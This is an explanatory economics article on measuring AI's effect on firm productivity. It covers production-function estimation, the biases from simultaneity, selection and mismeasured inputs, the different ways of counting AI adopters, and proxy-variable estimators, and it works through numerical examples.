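# Measuring AI's effect on firm productivity with production functions

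## What a production function measures

A production function is an equation that relates a firm's output to its labour, capital and other inputs. Economists have worked with such equations for about two centuries. Levinsohn and Petrin (2003), in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables*, mention Von Thünen, who collected data on his own farm in the 1820s to measure how much an extra unit of each input added to output. The data now come mostly from company accounts and official business surveys, and researchers are often more interested in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the inputs don't explain, than in the inputs themselves.

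In a typical narrow manufacturing industry in the United States or Canada, a producer at the 90th percentile of TFP gets about twice as much output from the same inputs as one at the 10th, according to *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity* (De Loecker and Syverson, 2021), a survey of the field. Researchers who study AI at the firm level examine whether adopting it moves a firm up that range, and how far. They estimate a production function, which is the most difficult step, then use it to compute each firm's TFP and compare firms that use AI with firms that don't.

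### The equation and its terms

The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

y = b_l · l + b_k · k + w + e

Here y is the log of the firm's output, l the log of its labour (headcount, hours or the wage bill) and k the log of its capital stock. The coefficients b_l and b_k are output elasticities. Each is the percentage rise in output from a one per cent increase in that input, with the other input held fixed. Any constant for the average efficiency of all firms can be included in w.

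The researcher observes neither of the last two terms, w and e, and nearly everything that follows depends on the difference between them. Managers know w, or can predict it, when they decide how many people to hire and how much to buy, but they learn e only afterwards. In *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015) explain that w might be managerial ability, the expected downtime of the machines or the rainfall a farmer expects in that location, while e is the departure from those expectations in a given year, plus any error in recording output. Eberhardt and Helmers (2019), in *Untested Assumptions and Data Slicing*, quote an older description of the firm's own productivity from Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*: "the technical knowledge, the will, effort and luck of a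 given entrepreneur".

Once a researcher has the elasticities, TFP is y − b_l · l − b_k · k, which equals w + e. For one firm in one year, the noise in e can be much larger than w, so studies average over many firms. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes the effects of anything the researcher measured badly or left out.

### A running example

Suppose the true elasticities are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital. Eberhardt and Helmers expect values close to these because between 60 and 80 per cent of a typical firm's income goes to labour, and an input's share of cost equals its elasticity when a firm minimises cost, can adjust every input freely and has constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output).

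A firm that uses AI might have 10 log points more value added, 8 log points more labour and 4 log points more capital than a similar firm that does not. (A log point is a difference of 0.01 in natural logarithms, which is close to one per cent when the difference is small; 10 log points is about 10.5 per cent.) The extra labour explains 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 log points of the difference in value added, and the extra capital explains 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The remaining 3.2 log points (10 − 5.6 − 1.2) are the TFP gap.

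The adopter has 10 points more output and 8 points more labour, so its labour productivity, or output per worker, is only 2 points higher. That is 1.2 points less than the TFP gap, because the adopter has 4 points less capital per worker and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Labour productivity depends on both TFP and the amount of equipment each worker has, so it can understate or overstate a difference in TFP. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of European firms, finds that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4 per cent on average in the short run, and attributes the rise to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker. With a capital elasticity of 0.3, capital deepening alone would need about 13 per cent more capital per worker to produce that rise. This looks like a lot for the short run, so TFP may well have risen too, but output per worker alone cannot show how much each contributed.

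The example uses value added, which is gross output (roughly, everything the firm produces, at its selling price) minus spending on materials, energy and other bought-in inputs. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers (2017), in *How Heterogeneous is Productivity?*, estimated productivity with both measures on plant data from Chile and Colombia. Across Chilean manufacturing, the 90th-percentile firm was about nine times as productive as the 10th when they used value added, and about twice as productive when they used gross output with bought-in inputs on the right-hand side of the equation. A common shortcut converts a value-added gap into a gross-output gap by multiplying it by value added's share of gross output. If bought-in inputs take up half of gross output, the adopter's 3.2 points become 1.6. But the shortcut is an approximation for small changes and is unreliable when output also contains shocks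 that arrive after the firm has chosen its inputs. It performed poorly in their data. Readers therefore need to know which kind of output the researchers used to interpret an AI effect of "3 per cent on TFP".

### Why least squares overstates labour

Nobody observes the elasticities, so they have to be estimated. The obvious method is ordinary least squares regression, which finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. Suppose a researcher runs this regression on a large sample of firms and gets 0.85 for labour and 0.15 for capital. The adopter's estimated TFP gap is then 10 − 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 4 = 2.6 log points, but the true gap is 3.2.

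The reason goes back to Marschak and Andrews. Firms choose their labour, and they choose it with w in view. Consider a firm that takes prices and wages as given, has a fixed capital stock this year, and hires until the last worker adds just enough output to cover the wage. Eberhardt and Helmers solve that condition for labour. Apart from terms for prices and wages, which all firms share, it gives

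l = (w + b_k · k) / (1 − b_l)

With the true elasticities the divisor is 0.3, so a firm that is 1 log point more productive hires about 3.3 log points more labour at the same capital, and a firm with 1 log point more capital hires 1 log point more labour. Because more productive firms employ more labour, the labour coefficient in a regression that omits w includes part of the effect of w.

The size of the bias depends on what else makes labour vary. If productivity were the only reason that firms with equal capital had different headcounts, labour and capital together would determine w exactly, and least squares would give an elasticity of 1 for labour and 0 for capital. Suppose instead that productivity accounts for only half of the variance in the log ratio of labour to capital, and unrelated things such as slow hiring or local wage differences account for the rest. If capital is also uncorrelated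 with w, least squares gives exactly 0.85 for labour and 0.15 for capital. The capital estimate falls by as much as the labour estimate rises, even though capital is uncorrelated with w, because firms with more capital also have more labour and the regression has to divide the credit for output between them.

Levinsohn and Petrin analyse the general case with two inputs. If labour responds to productivity and is uncorrelated with capital, only the labour coefficient is biased. If the two inputs are positively correlated, as they usually are across firms of different sizes, the estimated labour coefficient tends to be too high and the capital coefficient too low. The same usually holds when capital also responds to productivity, provided that labour responds more strongly. Measurement error in capital has a similar effect, because it biases capital's coefficient towards zero and raises labour's.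 With many inputs, there is no general rule for the direction of the bias.

Even when the direction of the bias in the elasticities is known, the AI estimate can be too high or too low. In the example, least squares understates the gap because the adopter's labour advantage is larger than its capital advantage. If the adopter instead had 4 points more labour and 8 points more capital, the true TFP gap would be 4.8 and least squares would give 5.4. Least squares would therefore overstate the productivity of a firm that bought servers and held its headcount steady. An error of 0.6 points is not small compared with the effects being measured. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) finds that surveyed executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and that more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect over the past three.

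### Three obstacles

Firms choose inputs knowing their own productivity, so inputs and productivity move together, a problem economists call simultaneity. AI makes it worse in one respect, since managers also know w when they decide whether to adopt AI. Comparing each firm only with its own past removes productivity differences that never change, but w does change, and Ackerberg and colleagues note that this approach has tended to give implausibly low capital coefficients. Input prices could provide an outside source of variation, but researchers seldom observe them for individual firms, and even when they do, a high wage may reflect better workers. Proxy-variable estimators are popular for these reasons, because they infer w from a firm's observable choices, such as how much it invests or what materials it buys.

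Selection means that the firms a researcher compares, or observes at all, are not a random sample. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that around 70 per cent of firms use AI, particularly younger and more productive ones. If the adopter in the running example was already 2 points more productive before it bought any AI, then AI can explain only 1.2 of the 3.2 points, even if the elasticities are perfect. A 2-point head start is easy to miss when good and bad producers differ twofold, or by about 69 log points. Survival also causes selection. Unproductive firms close, but a large capital stock gives a firm a reason to stay open through a bad year. The surviving firms with little capital therefore tend to be productive, and the estimated capital elasticity is too low. Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics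 of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, dealt with simultaneity and exit together and got markedly different, more plausible coefficients than traditional methods gave.

The accounts also leave out some inputs. Intangible capital covers lasting assets such as redesigned processes, data and trained staff, and getting much out of AI seems to require a lot of it. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, compares two teams of employees. One puts up an office building, which standard accounting counts as output. The other reorganises the company around AI, and the accounts show the wages but no output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the new organisation helps to produce goods but isn't counted as an input, so measured productivity is too high. Economists call this dip and overshoot the productivity J-curve. Some of the adopter's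 3.2 points might therefore be the return on an earlier, uncounted investment. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces firms' productivity gains from AI to organisation capital, the firm-specific knowledge that staff build up by doing the work. Whether to call that a gain in TFP or the return on an input is partly a matter of definition, but it matters to anyone asking what the gain cost.

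### Firm panels, task experiments and growth accounting

Production functions are a natural fit for firm panels, which follow many firms over several years. Researchers use these panels to estimate whether a firm that adopts AI gets more output from the same inputs than it would have without AI. All three obstacles apply.

In a task experiment, researchers give an AI tool to some workers and withhold it from others, usually at random, and compare how fast or how well the two groups work. Random assignment removes the bias from simultaneity and from selection into adoption. But the experiment measures only the effect on the task, which can be large even when the firm's output barely changes, because the task is a small part of the job or because work finished sooner waits at the next stage. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reported substantial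 gains on certain tasks but a minimal effect on aggregate productivity, which it attributed to low adoption at the time.

Growth accounting splits a whole economy's output growth into the contributions of labour, capital and a TFP remainder, and the question here is how much of that growth AI accounts for. Adding up firm-level gains does not give the answer, because an adopter that wins customers from a rival raises its own sales, and perhaps its measured productivity, with little change in the total. Aggregate productivity can also rise without any plant improving, if capital moves to the more productive plants. Pakes and Olley found that this was the main reason productivity in American telecommunications equipment grew faster after deregulation. For the United States, Syverson puts growth in output per hour at about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, against 1.5 per cent in the 2010s.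 He doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because it began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, but he thinks AI could be contributing by now.

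## Measuring output, inputs and AI use

The running example assumed that we knew the adopter's output, labour and capital, and which firm was the adopter. Researchers get all four from records that companies and statistical offices keep for other reasons, and most of these records are poorly suited to AI.

### Finding the firms that use AI

Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reviews the available data and argues that the choice of data can change a study's conclusion. Some data cover firms that invent AI, while others cover firms that use it. A firm may build its own AI capability or buy it, and its share price may move on investors' expectations before the firm has done anything. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, sorted 44 recent firm-level studies partly along the same lines. Patent data include only developers,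 and a single vendor's customer records include only buyers. Only six of the 44 studies compared firms that build AI with firms that buy it.

Official surveys come closest to asking a representative set of firms about their AI use. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 1.2 million businesses a year. Until October 2025 it asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10 to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Firms had barely changed in the meantime. In Europe, where the official survey lists eight AI technologies and counts use for any purpose, the share of firms that use AI for anything is on average five times the share that use it in production.

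The person who fills in the form may also not know whether the firm uses AI. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that studies of the Census Bureau's annual survey drop the "do not know" replies, while studies of the Business Trends survey keep them in the denominator. About 10 or 11 per cent of respondents gave that reply in late 2025, so the same forms give an AI use rate of 18 per cent if those replies are kept and about 20 per cent if they are dropped.

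Researchers who need a longer history can count a firm's AI-skilled employees, as Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021) do in *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data*, using résumés and job advertisements. This gives a quantity rather than a yes or no, and Babina describes 15 years of such data for US public firms. But a law firm that buys an AI assistant for every lawyer and hires no engineers scores zero on this measure. Advertisements also leave out the skilled people a firm already has, and one that mentions AI may be for a job building models or just using a chatbot.

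Records of software installations and vendor accounts capture many of the buyers that hiring data miss. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the financial accounts of US public companies. The linked data show the week each firm adopted the product and how heavily the firm uses it. Among firms that had joined by June 2025, the volume of text that ChatGPT generated roughly quadrupled by March 2026, an increase that a yes/no adoption variable would miss. The data exclude personal accounts, use through OpenAI's programming interface and all rival products, so a company that uses only a competitor's model is counted among the 11,784 non-adopters. Installation databases that cover many vendors have less of this problem, but they record only whether a program is installed, not whether anyone uses it.

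Companies' statements to investors are another source of data on AI use. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, searched 340,361 earnings calls for AI keywords and had a language model judge whether each passage described AI that the company was actually deploying or investing in. They counted a firm as an adopter after two consecutive quarters with such a passage. The model agreed with hand labels on 87.2 per cent of 500 test sentences, but on only 71 per cent of those where its confidence was in the 70s. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, scored annual reports from 1 to 5 in a similar way, on the grounds that the law against false statements in these filings limits exaggeration. Both methods cover only listed firms, and only the AI use that managers think worth mentioning.

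Occupational AI exposure measures how much of a firm's work AI could do, whether or not the firm uses it. Researchers score each occupation and average the scores over the firm's staff. The advantage is that a firm's mix of occupations in, say, 2021 cannot have been a response to ChatGPT. The drawback is that exposed firms may not use AI much. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, show workers the ten main tasks of their occupation and record which ones they use generative AI for. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary, more than 80 per cent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 per cent have at least half.

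An exposure estimate therefore measures the effect of employing people who could use AI. Suppose highly exposed firms have TFP growth 0.8 percentage points higher than other firms and are 25 percentage points more likely to use AI. The implied effect of use is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 percentage points, but only if exposure affects productivity through AI alone. That is a strong assumption, because exposed firms employ many office workers and differ from factories and restaurants in many other ways.

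The resulting adoption rates for late 2025 differ widely. Three come from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and one from the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-advertising site.

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allen, executive survey | US workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries using AI, reported by executives | 69% |
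| Allen, household survey | US workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Rice and Guerrini | Listed firms worldwide mentioning AI on an earnings call | about 35% |
| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500 firms reporting AI in production or deeper use | 21% |
| Allen, Census Bureau survey | US firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Firms counted as adopters from their job advertisements | about 6% |

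Much of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent comes from weighting. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce, and they adopt AI the most.

### One survey, two definitions

The table mixes differences in definition with differences in sample. The 2021 survey of US manufacturing plants isolates the effect of the definition, because it asked the same plants two sets of questions about AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*) helped the Census Bureau write the questions. One set covered AI in six business functions, such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. The other covered specific technologies, such as machine vision and speech recognition. Some plant managers remember that their forecasting software has AI in it but would not call it machine learning, while managers whose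 plants train their own models recognise the technical terms.

About 23 per cent of plants reported using AI in at least one of these answers. When McElheran and colleagues kept only the technologies that an earlier Census survey had listed, the figure was 13 per cent. Neither figure includes predictive analytics (statistical forecasting that does not learn by itself), which nearly 65 per cent of plants used. If it counted as AI, most plants would have been adopters five years ago.

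The choice of definition affects the productivity estimate as well as the number of adopters. Suppose AI users are 3.2 points more productive, as in the running example, and misclassified plants are on average as productive as other plants with the same true AI status. If the broad definition is correct, 23 per cent of plants use AI. A researcher who uses the narrow definition then counts 87 plants in every hundred as non-users, although 10 of them use AI, and her estimated gap falls to 3.2 × (1 − 10/87) = 2.8 points. If the narrow definition is correct, only 13 per cent use AI. A researcher who uses the broad definition then counts 23 plants in every hundred as adopters, although 10 of them don't use AI, and her estimated gap falls to 3.2 × 13/23 = 1.8 points. When AI use is rare, counting a non-user as a user biases the estimate much more than missing a user.

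### Why noise shrinks the estimate

The same thing happens with a continuous measure, such as AI spending per worker. Suppose the recorded value equals the true value plus random noise that has nothing to do with the truth or with anything else in the equation. Economists call this classical measurement error. In a large sample, least squares gives

true effect × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true AI use across firms and N is the variance of the noise. Some firms with high recorded use are there only because of a positive error. Their output is no higher for it, so the line that relates output to recorded use is too flat.

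If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in recorded AI use, a true effect of 3.2 points is estimated as 2.6. Controlling for size and industry lowers the estimate further, because these variables absorb real differences in AI use but none of the noise. If they absorb half of the true variance, the estimate drops to 2.1. Comparing each firm with its own past lowers it even more. If true use has a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next and the errors are independent each year, more than half of the variance in year-to-year changes is noise, and the estimate is 1.4 even without controls.

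Rice and Guerrini have some evidence of this. When they counted only passages that the language model classified with at least 90 per cent confidence, the estimated fall in revenue growth after adoption went from 2 points to 4, and they think noise had been hiding part of the effect. That is plausible, but the stricter rule also cut the sample from 1,296 matched pairs of firms to 633, and firms that talk most concretely about AI may have changed more.

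Errors in reported AI use may also be correlated with productivity. Allen notes that senior managers may now feel pressure to report AI use as an efficiency initiative. If managers of productive firms are the most likely to do so, the estimated effect of AI can be too high.

### Where AI spending lands in the books

A firm that uses AI also pays for it, usually, and measured TFP depends on which line of the accounts the payment falls in.

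Servers that the firm buys count as capital. The researcher attributes some extra output to them, so TFP rises only if AI adds more than that. Servers become obsolete in a few years, so a dollar of servers costs the firm far more per year than a dollar of buildings and has to earn more. A capital stock that adds up purchase values gives the two dollars equal weight.

Subscriptions, usage fees and cloud bills count as intermediate inputs. When output is measured as value added, the researcher subtracts them before running the regression. A firm that spends $1 on an AI subscription and produces $1 more output with the same staff shows no gain in value added or TFP. This is correct because the AI has only covered its cost.

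Counting owned computing as capital and rented computing as a bought-in input makes equally efficient firms look unequal. Suppose two firms each sell 100 of output, pay 35 in wages and use computing worth 3 a year. One owns its servers and spends 50 on bought-in inputs. The other rents its computing and spends 53. Value added is 50 for the owner and 47 for the renter, a gap of 6.2 log points. Suppose also that servers cost 30 per cent of their purchase price per year to own, and other capital 12 per cent. The owner then has 10 of servers and 100 of other capital, while the renter has only the 100. With a capital coefficient of 0.3, the owner's extra capital explains 0.3 × 9.5 = 2.9 points of the gap. The remaining 3.3 points look like higher TFP at the owner. Using gross output instead of value added reduces this false gap to about 1.5 points.

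This can bias an AI estimate in either direction, depending on who rents. McElheran and colleagues found that plants that use more AI also spend more on cloud computing but don't own more computer equipment, which would make AI users look less productive than they are. The same plants have more capital of other kinds, and where the accounts understate it, the estimate credits some of its contribution to AI. The study of European firms in the previous section attributed the gains in labour productivity to capital deepening, while Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* that capital deepening is not the main driver. Renting may help explain this disagreement, because a firm that rents its AI adds nothing to its capital stock.

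AI engineers count as labour, and measured productivity depends on whether the researcher uses headcount or the wage bill. If a firm with 100 staff replaces two of them with engineers who earn three times the average wage, headcount stays the same and the wage bill rises by 4 per cent. With a labour elasticity of 0.7, measured TFP is 2.7 points higher with headcount than with the wage bill, because the engineers' extra skill is counted as productivity. When AI-skilled staff are also the measure of AI use, they appear in the equation twice, and the AI coefficient shows only what an engineer adds beyond an ordinary worker.

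The data omit staff's use of AI on their own accounts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of US firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, but that workers used it for their tasks in 23 per cent, sometimes without any formal adoption by the firm. Any output from private use has no recorded input, so all of it counts as TFP. Because this output often arises in firms classed as non-adopters, it raises their measured productivity and shrinks the estimated gap between them and adopters.

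### Revenue is not output

Company accounts rarely record how many units a firm made, so researchers divide its sales by an industry price index. This removes the industry's average price change but not the difference between that average and the firm's own price change. The resulting TFP is revenue productivity, which in logs equals physical efficiency plus the firm's relative price.

Two cases show how misleading this can be. Both assume constant returns to scale and a demand elasticity of −4, so a 1 per cent price rise reduces the volume sold by 4 per cent. One firm learns from an AI pricing tool that it has been charging too little and raises its price by 1 per cent. Another uses AI to produce 2 per cent more from the same inputs and passes the whole saving on to customers. The changes below are in log points.

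| | Pricing tool | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical efficiency | 0 | +2 |
| Price | +1 | −2 |
| Quantity sold | −4 | +8 |
| Inputs | −4 | +6 |
| Revenue | −3 | +6 |
| Revenue productivity (revenue minus inputs) | +1 | 0 |

Revenue productivity rises for the firm that only raised its price, but not for the firm that became more efficient and lowered its price. With constant returns to scale and unchanged input prices, revenue productivity moves one for one with the markup, the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. If the efficient firm had kept its price the same, its revenue productivity would have risen by the full 2 points.

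A price difference has a larger proportional effect on value added than on revenue. If bought-in inputs cost half of revenue, charging 1 per cent more for the same quantities raises value added by 2 per cent. A price difference of 1.6 per cent could therefore account for the whole 3.2-point gap in the running example.

In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) compared physical and revenue productivity in American industries whose output is easy to measure in physical units, such as concrete and sugar. Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, whereas plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher prices. New producers charged less than established producers, so revenue data understated their productivity. If young firms that use AI also charge less, a study based on sales will understate their productivity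 gains too.

The missing price also distorts the estimated elasticities, as Klette and Griliches (1996) showed in *The Inconsistency of Common Scale Estimators When Output Prices Are Unobserved and Endogenous*. A firm has to lower its price to sell more. With a demand elasticity of −4, a 1 per cent rise in quantity lowers the price by 0.25 per cent, so revenue rises by only 0.75 per cent. If the true elasticities are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, a regression of revenue on inputs gives 0.525 and 0.225, and the firm seems to have decreasing returns to scale. The residual is three-quarters of the firm's efficiency plus a quarter of any shift in demand for its product.

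Computing TFP with these smaller coefficients changes the result for both firms in the table. The firm with the pricing tool gets −3 − 0.75 × (−4) = 0, and the firm with the efficiency gain gets 6 − 0.75 × 6 = 1.5. So two studies can both report "revenue productivity" but get different results for the same firm if one takes its elasticities from cost shares and the other from a revenue regression.

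### When firm-level prices are missing

The best remedy is to use price data. Statistical offices collect prices from samples of firms to build producer price indices, and researchers can sometimes link these prices to the firms' accounts. This works better for cement than for consultancy, which has no agreed unit of output. Even when the unit is clear, a higher price may reflect a better product.

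A researcher who lacks price data can model demand instead. Klette and Griliches did this by adding total industry output to the regression. In the example, its coefficient would be 0.25, which implies a demand elasticity of −4, and dividing the other coefficients by 0.75 recovers 0.7 and 0.3. De Loecker (2011), in *Product Differentiation, Multiproduct Firms, and Estimating the Impact of Trade Liberalization on Productivity*, developed the idea for Belgian textile firms. Standard methods implied that abolishing all trade protection would raise their productivity by 8 per cent, but correcting for prices and demand reduced the estimate to 2 per cent. The simple version of the method assumes that all firms in an industry face the same demand elasticity. It also requires a variable that shifts only demand to separate efficiency from demand. This matters for AI, which may well both cut costs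 and make the product more attractive.

Markup estimates only partly solve this problem. For an input that the firm can adjust freely, a cost-minimising firm's markup equals the input's output elasticity divided by its share of revenue. If purchased inputs have an elasticity of 0.5 and take 37.5 per cent of revenue, the markup is 0.5 / 0.375 = 1.33, so the price is a third above marginal cost. If revenue productivity rises after adoption but the markup doesn't, more expensive inputs or mismeasurement are the more likely explanations. A rising markup is harder to interpret, because raising the price by 1 per cent increases it by about the same amount as cutting costs by 1 per cent and keeping the price fixed.

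Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, argue that the elasticity in this formula has to be the output elasticity. A revenue regression gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 instead, and dividing this by the input's revenue share, also 0.375, gives a markup of 1, as it would whatever the true markup was. Researchers can partly avoid this problem if every firm in an industry has the same technology, because the unknown elasticity is then the same for all of them and differences in markups show up in the revenue shares alone. That assumption is harder to defend when comparing AI adopters with non-adopters. If AI subscriptions replace some staff and raise bought-in inputs from 37.5 to 39 per cent of revenue, the estimated markup falls by about 4 per cent even if prices and costs have not changed.

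Bond and colleagues add that the formula also fails when firms use part of the input to attract customers rather than to produce. Marketing and sales is the most common use of AI among European adopters, at 35 per cent, and 52 per cent of American adopters use AI for it. A researcher with only sales data can at least estimate the AI effect separately for industries whose firms sell at a world price, such as basic metals or grain. These firms cannot raise their own prices, so a gain in their revenue productivity is much more likely to be a gain in efficiency.

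## Estimating the production function with a proxy variable

Even with perfect records of output, labour and capital, a researcher cannot observe w, the productivity that managers know about when they hire. A proxy-variable estimator infers w from something the firm did. Suppose two bakeries have the same ovens and the same number of bakers, but one orders 5 per cent more flour. Its owner presumably expects to get more bread out of the same staff. The researcher can infer the difference in w from the flour orders and control for it when estimating the elasticities.

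### From investment to materials

Olley and Pakes used investment as the proxy. In their model, a firm's investment depends only on its capital stock and its productivity, w, and of two firms with equal capital, the more productive one always invests more. Each combination of capital and investment therefore corresponds to exactly one level of productivity. The researcher doesn't need to know the formula for this relationship, because a flexible polynomial in capital and investment can approximate it. Regressing output on labour and this polynomial controls for w, so the labour coefficient should be free of bias. A second stage estimates the capital elasticity.

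Investment is an awkward proxy, though. Many plants invest nothing in a given year, and the researcher has to drop them because zero investment is compatible with many levels of w. Firms' costs of installing equipment also differ in ways the researcher cannot observe. Levinsohn and Petrin therefore replaced investment with intermediate inputs such as materials, fuel or electricity, which firms buy every year and can adjust quickly.

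Ackerberg and colleagues found a flaw in both versions. If a firm chooses labour and materials based only on its capital and productivity, then capital and materials together determine labour exactly. Once the regression includes a polynomial in capital and materials, labour has no independent variation from which to estimate its coefficient. Software still produces an estimate because the polynomial is only an approximation, but that estimate is right only in special cases, for example if workers call in sick after the firm has ordered its materials.

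They fix this by putting labour into the polynomial as well and estimating both elasticities in the second stage. This also makes the method robust to lasting wage differences that the researcher cannot observe. A firm that pays low wages hires more people, but among firms with equal labour and capital, the wage has no further effect on how much material a firm orders. Wooldridge (2009) proposed estimating both stages in one step, which also avoids the collinearity and makes standard errors easier to compute. However, his version leaves labour out of the materials equation, so unobserved wage differences still bias the estimates. It also requires searching over many more parameters at once.

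Ackerberg and colleagues compared the estimators on simulated data for 1,000 firms over ten years. Wages and the cost of installing equipment differed between firms, and firms chose labour before they fully knew their productivity. The last two columns show the results when random noise raised the proxy's variance by half.

| Estimator | Labour | Capital | Labour, noisy proxy | Capital, noisy proxy |
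|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pakes and Olley (investment) | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Levinsohn and Petrin (materials) | 0.00 | 1.12 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Ackerberg and colleagues (materials, with labour in the polynomial) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

They chose this design to favour their own method. In another design, with equal wages and random errors in labour, both materials-based methods recovered the true values, and the older one was more precise. But the older method was also more sensitive to noise in materials. With the same amount of noise, its labour estimate rose to 0.80, compared with 0.62 for their method.

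### The procedure step by step

The researcher needs the logs of value added (y), labour (l), capital (k) and materials (m) for each firm and year, corrected for price changes, with at least two consecutive years per firm. She also needs a law of motion for productivity:

w = g(w₋₁) + u

The subscript −1 marks last year's value, and u is the productivity innovation, which nobody could have predicted last year. In the simplest case, g(w₋₁) is r · w₋₁. If r is 0.7, a firm that was 10 points ahead last year will be 7 points plus u ahead this year.

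Everything else depends on what the firm knew when it chose each input. The firm ordered this year's capital last year, so this year's capital cannot respond to u. It may have chosen this year's labour after learning u, so this year's labour can respond, but last year's cannot. It chose its materials after learning w, either at the same time as labour or later. Given its labour and capital, a more productive firm orders more materials, and productivity is the only factor affecting the order that the researcher cannot observe.

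1. Regress y on every term of a third-degree polynomial in l, k and m (19 terms and a constant) and an indicator for each year. Save the fitted values, F. Because the polynomial controls for w, F estimates the output that the firm planned, b_l · l + b_k · k + w, and the residual estimates e. The individual coefficients have no meaning.
2. Pick trial values of b_l and b_k, and compute w = F − b_l · l − b_k · k for every firm and year.
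3. Regress this w on the same firm's w₋₁, its square and its cube, again with year indicators. The residual is the trial value of u.
4. Average u · k over all firms and years, and then u · l₋₁. At the true elasticities both averages should be close to zero, because the firm settled k and l₋₁ before anyone knew u.
5. Let a search routine repeat steps 2 to 4 until the sum of the two squared averages is as small as possible. With two conditions and two unknowns, the minimum should be practically zero.
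6. For standard errors, draw firms at random with replacement until the new sample has as many firms as the old one. Keep every year of each firm drawn, and give a firm drawn twice two different identifiers so that the lags don't get mixed up. Repeat steps 1 to 5 on at least 200 such samples. The standard deviation of the estimates across samples is the standard error.

The adopter from the running example illustrates steps 2 and 3. Measured relative to the average firm, its F is 10, its l is 8 and its k is 4 this year. Last year they were 7, 5 and 4. At trial elasticities of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, its w is 3.2 this year and 2.3 last year, so with r = 0.7 its innovation u is 3.2 − 0.7 × 2.3 = 1.6. At 0.85 and 0.15, u is 1.1. We cannot tell from one firm which pair is right. But if the trial elasticity of labour is wrong, u includes some of the variation in labour for every firm.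 Firms that employed many people last year tend to do so again, so u is then correlated with past labour across the sample.

The search can also end at a wrong answer that satisfies both conditions. If firms have constant returns to scale and hire until the last worker's output just covers the wage, output per worker is proportional to the wage. At an elasticity of 1 for labour and 0 for capital, the computed w is output per worker, so it tracks the wage. Wages also have a law of motion, and their surprises are unrelated to k and l₋₁. Ackerberg and colleagues noticed this false solution and ignored it in their simulations. They suspected that it would not occur where hiring and firing are costly. In the running example, the least-squares estimates of 0.85 and 0.15 lie exactly halfway between the truth and the false solution, so they are a poor place to start the search. At the false solution,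 the adopter's TFP gap would be 2.0 points, the same as its lead in labour productivity.

### When materials do not reveal productivity

The scalar unobservable assumption is that w is the only unseen reason why one firm orders more materials than another with the same labour and capital in the same year. Differences in demand are the most obvious threat. If a toy maker has a surprise hit and can't hire quickly, it buys in more finished parts, and the researcher mistakes its popularity for productivity. A firm that negotiates a discount from its supplier also buys more. In an industry dominated by a few large firms, each firm's order depends on how productive its rivals are, and the rivals may not be in the data. A firm tied to a long supply contract cannot order more when its productivity rises. Costs of adjusting labour or capital cause no problem in this procedure, although they can invalidate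 the investment proxy.

Managers' mistaken beliefs about productivity don't undermine every proxy estimator. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024) simulated firms with biased expectations of their own productivity. The biases distorted investment, violating the assumption behind the Pakes and Olley estimator, but preserved the link between materials and productivity that the two later estimators need.

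AI can break the assumption too. A successful AI marketing campaign leads a firm to order more materials without making production more efficient. If the proxy is total spending on purchased inputs, it also includes the AI subscription, so the researcher overestimates a firm's w simply because it pays for AI. Using physical materials or fuel as the proxy avoids this second problem. Electricity is a bad choice if adopters run their own servers.

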